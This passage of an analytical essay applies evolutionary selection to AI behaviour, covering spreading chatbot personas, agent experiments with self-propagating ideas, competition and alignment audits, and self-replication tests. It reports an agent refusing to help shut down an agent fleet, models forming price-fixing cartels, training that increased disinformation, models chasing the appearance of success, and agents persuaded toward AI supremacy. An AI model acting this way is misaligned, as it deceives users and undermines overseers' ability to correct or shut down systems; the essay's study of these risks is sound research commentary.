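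The strength of the selection is much harder to judge, because Lopez was looking for accounts that fitted the pattern, and a prompt that nobody copied would leave few traces. The timing suggests that the personas depended heavily on one model, GPT-4o. They were almost unknown before 2025, multiplied from the start of April, several weeks before the flattering update, and declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But the withdrawal can't easily explain the whole decline, because subscribers regained access to the model within days.

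A commenter objected that calling the personas parasites leaves out why people spread them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and in distress may post its messages out of kindness, and describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers would leave out something similar. Lopez replied that a persona can still do harm when the people spreading it mean well. Both can be right, but the commenter has identified a gap in the Darwinian account, which still has to explain why these texts spread when most of what chatbots write does not.

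*Persona Parasitology* tries to make the comparison with parasites testable. It argues that the pattern of text is the thing that reproduces and the persona is only a symptom, so even a sincere persona could belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. A pattern that depends on one long relationship should be fairly mild, because it needs the user to stay healthy. One that spreads through public posts can do more harm, because the user only has to stay well long enough to post. The essay therefore predicts distinct strains, each specialised for one route, and says that if the strains all look alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Strains that mix routes would also count against the theory, and Lopez had already found that people often combined several.

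Chatbot characters can also pass between models through training text, without anybody trying to preserve them. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 fairy tales by twelve models, collected to study how Sydney, the character behind Microsoft's search chatbot of early 2023, persists in later models. Models given Microsoft's original instructions wrote some of the tales, and models told only "You are Sydney" wrote others. The second group could know about Sydney only from training data, so comparing the groups can show how much of the character models learn from that data.

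### Ideas that spread among agents

Researchers can study such spread more carefully in a population they control. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set up teams of six agents working on a programming project. They instructed one agent in each team to convert the others to an idea such as love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. To find instructions that worked, they had a language model rewrite candidate instructions over several generations, guided by how far each had spread.

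Milder ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but agents running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could continue only if the agent that heard it had written it into its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the number of agents carrying an idea will keep growing if each carrier meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing the idea on at one meeting. If that chance is 16%, each carrier must meet at least seven others.

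Many of the ideas changed as they spread. One message about AI welfare began by urging agents to write down their views on AI rights. Later copies kept only a promise to treat the next mind as real, but they spread just as well. This is a large transmission effect in the Price equation, since each copy differed from its parent in a consistent direction. Some messages evolved to include an order to copy them word for word, which partly prevented such changes.

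Ideas with very different content also came to share themes, including consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction role-play. In one case, the experimenters asked an agent carrying the AI welfare idea for tips on shutting down an outdated fleet of agents. The agent had not been retrained or threatened with shutdown, but it declined, citing what it had read in its files about minds and erasure.

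This looks like Hendrycks's fitness convergence, but a language model wrote the new variants and had been given the goal of making a belief catch on. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideologies, in which case the resemblance comes from human writing. Rerunning the evolution with random edits, or with a model trained without science fiction, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

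### Whether competition rewards alignment

Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has been making AI safer, because the pressure to release new models gave developers a strong incentive to build better tools for finding and fixing misbehaviour. His main example is Petri, an auditing agent that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other faults in a model while a second model scores the result. By such measures, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved substantially during 2025, though he names xAI as the exception.

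Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the same trend in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Earlier in 2025, models with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 scored better in automated audits than Sonnet 4.5, which had improved on the models released in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike credits simple measures for the improvement, such as small sets of training examples aimed at a particular fault.

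These scores are good evidence that developers could improve their models, but weaker evidence that the market made them do it. If customers had been abandoning badly aligned models, the well-aligned ones should have gained market share, but neither author reports market share. Engineers made the improvements they describe deliberately, between one model and its successor, so the change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. That makes it easy to reverse. Leike says that an evil version of Claude, just as capable as the real one, would be "pretty easy" to make.

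When training does reward a model for winning customers, alignment can get worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages, a simulated audience of twenty people chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. A second version of the training also used the audience's comments. The table shows the share of messages with harmful content before and after this second version.

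| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. In the one case that El and Zou checked with human readers, the readers also favored the trained model, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions 520 times out of 925. Nobody had rewarded dishonesty, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. This resembles what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

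El and Zou describe the harm as a trade-off for competitive success, which fits some rows of the table better than others. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Approval seems to select for whatever pleases a particular audience, which often includes falsehood but doesn't have to. Pilgrim and colleagues found something similar in a simulated market, where selecting agents for brevity made them less accurate.

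The steady improvement of 2025 also became uneven in 2026. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, and later found Mythos 5.1 better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was a partial step back from Opus 4.8 in a test where models run a simulated business. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

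Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behaviour that the audits may be missing. It says current models pursue the appearance of success at a task, mostly through a mixture of habits that did well in training, and blames poorly designed rewards. Customers who judge a model by how successful its work looks would favour the same behaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have so far been better aligned, but argues that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. After security incidents involving its models that summer, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release.

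Competition has been compatible with better-behaved models, at least where developers could measure the behaviour and had reason to care. Among self-preserving behaviours, this applies to open resistance to shutdown, which makes headlines and which companies have trained against. It does not apply to the user attachment that protected GPT-4o, because a company that measures how much people like its models may well count that attachment as a success.

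### Copying without people

In all these cases, people either made the copies or set up the system that made them. Government institutes and university groups have tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and models have completed at least some of the necessary steps in these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

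Models that can copy themselves or break into computers would evolve only if their copies also varied and kept reproducing outside human control.
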